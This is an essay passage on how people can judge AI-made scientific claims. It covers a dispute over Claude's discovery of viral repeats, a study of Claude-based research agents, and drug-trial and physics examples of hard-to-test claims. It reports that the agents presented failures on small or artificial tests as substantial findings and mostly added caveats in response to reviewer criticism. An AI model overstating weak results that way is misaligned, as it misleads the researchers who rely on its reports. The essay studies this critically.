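Mestre says he has no proof that Claude used his material, and thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the sequences and steered Claude towards them. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

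Further experiments on the virus can't settle this dispute, because the repeats would be the same whoever saw them first. Anthropic's tests of its models are more relevant. Infobae reports that the four most capable of seven models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. When the DNA was in files and the models had a set of analysis tools, one model noticed them in only 32% of attempts, often because it never read a long enough stretch. So a model can probably spot the repeats without having read about them. Researchers could test this properly by planting artificial repeats in DNA that no model has seen. But even a perfect score would not explain why the agents picked this system out of 3,500, which is where a hint would have helped most.

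The dispute also affects how much the two groups' agreement is worth as evidence. If Claude found the system independently, two separate searches found the same thing, but if it had learned of the system from Mestre's files, its report added little to his, as with Goldman's expert who copies another. The RNA evidence overlaps too, since The Insider says that Mestre's group had identified the RNAs over a year earlier in data from a 2022 experiment, the same one that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. The repeats are in the genome in any case, but a new experiment would be better evidence about the RNAs than a second analysis of the old data.

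### Papers on questions the experts had already answered

A scientific paper can report its measurements correctly and still draw a conclusion they don't support. Judging this takes expertise in the question, and it helps to know how well experts judge work they could have done themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had experts judge such work in AI research, where experiments are usually computer runs.

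They took the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers and gave each to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing power for experiments and full access to the internet, but could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. The human authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they knew it far better than ordinary reviewers would. (When a leading AI conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.)

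The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as substantial findings, although such weak tests could easily have missed a real effect. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

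The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So in this case, judges weaker than the authors could see the faults, but the agents failed to make good use of the criticism.

Two rejections don't establish that the authors could tell good machine research from bad. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and somebody who rejected all such work unread would have given the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the authors might also have preferred their own approach. A stricter test would mix the agents' papers with good papers by other people on the same question and hide who wrote which. The authors had also already done the research themselves, so they had findings to compare the papers against. Reviewers of a result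 that no human could have produced would have to recognise a badly chosen dataset without having seen what a good one reveals.

### Drugs without a mechanism

Carter fears that discoveries will go unused if nobody can interpret them. Carter argues that a finding is useful only once people turn it into a treatment, a material or a policy, which they do through laboratories, clinics and regulators that rely on human concepts. The diabetes drug metformin looks like a counterexample because doctors prescribe it even though its mechanism is partly unknown. Carter answers that metformin came from a long series of human steps, from herbal medicine and purification to animal studies and clinical trials, and that AI discoveries may have no such history.

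A reader commenting at Asimov Press, which published the essay, compares a conclusion nobody can explain to a natural effect, "like a drug that works without us understanding the effect". This objection seems right for drugs. The history Carter describes consists largely of tests, and a molecule discovered by an AI system could go through the same ones. A regulator needs to know what the substance is, who should take it and how a trial will measure success, but not why anyone thought of trying it.

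Knowing how a drug works helps mainly with questions that tests have not answered, such as whether it has rare side effects. Phenformin, a close chemical relative of metformin, also lowers blood sugar. Doctors prescribed it for years before American regulators withdrew it in 1977 because it sometimes caused a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. Suppose that this happens to one patient in 2,000 each year. A trial that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have about a 61% chance (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no cases. It would need about 6,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Partly because of phenformin's record, metformin didn't reach the American market until 1995, almost four decades after European doctors began using it. If regulators had better understood how both drugs worked, they might have realized sooner that metformin was much safer.

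Some effects take too long to appear in an ordinary trial. Doctors can measure a fall in blood sugar within weeks, but patients also want to know whether they will live longer. The best evidence on whether the diabetes drug metformin prolongs life came from a British trial published in 1998. Over a median of 10.7 years, overweight patients who started on metformin were 36% less likely to die than those who received mainly dietary advice. If an AI system had claimed in 1958 that metformin would prolong such patients' lives, nobody could have confirmed it until decades later.

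Carter is more convincing when he worries that valuable discoveries will be lost in more output than any institution can read. If a hospital can run ten trials a year and has a thousand proposed molecules, reasons that experts could judge would help it choose which ten to test. Carter recommends new archives for AI findings, and separate AI systems to explain discoveries rather than make them. These systems' explanations would help the hospital choose only if they were more persuasive for good molecules than for bad ones.

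### Claims without a near-term test

Another comment at Asimov Press notes that if an AI system announced that a molecule cures Alzheimer's disease, people could ask about the mechanism and test the molecule, but they would have no way to check an announcement that the key to consciousness is a set of equations no human can understand. Most scientific claims lie between these extremes. Those most like a quiet chess move are precise enough to be true or false, but their consequences are too small or too distant to observe.

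Small effects can require enormous trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of evidence, each of the two groups in a trial needs about

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

patients, where *p* is the average death rate and *d* is the difference between the groups. If a treatment lowers the death rate from 10% to 8%, this gives about 3,300 patients per group. If it lowers the rate only to 9.8%, it gives about 357,000. The second claim is the medical equivalent of "slightly better". It could matter a great deal in a common disease, but hardly any hospital system could check it.

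Other claims would take too long to test. Some theories in particle physics predict that protons, which are in the nucleus of every atom, eventually decay. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors about 22,500 tonnes of water, which contain 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If protons lasted 10³⁶ years on average, about one would decay in the tank every 133 years. The detector has recorded no decay so far. That result fits equally well with a theory that predicts this lifetime and one in which protons last forever, much as a drawn chess game fits an evaluation of either +0.4 or 0.0.

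Scientists sometimes accept a claim they cannot yet test because the theory behind it has succeeded elsewhere. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists detected them about a century later. Most physicists expected them long before the detection because his theory had passed many other tests. An AI system's theory could earn trust in the same way if it also made predictions that people could check within a few years.

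But a theory can succeed many times and then fail in a new range of conditions. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to calculate where an unseen planet must be to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 he applied the same reasoning to a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit and concluded that one or more unseen bodies were orbiting closer to the Sun. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing such a planet, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist. Newton's theory is slightly wrong that close to the Sun, and nobody explained Mercury's orbit correctly until Einstein did in 1915.
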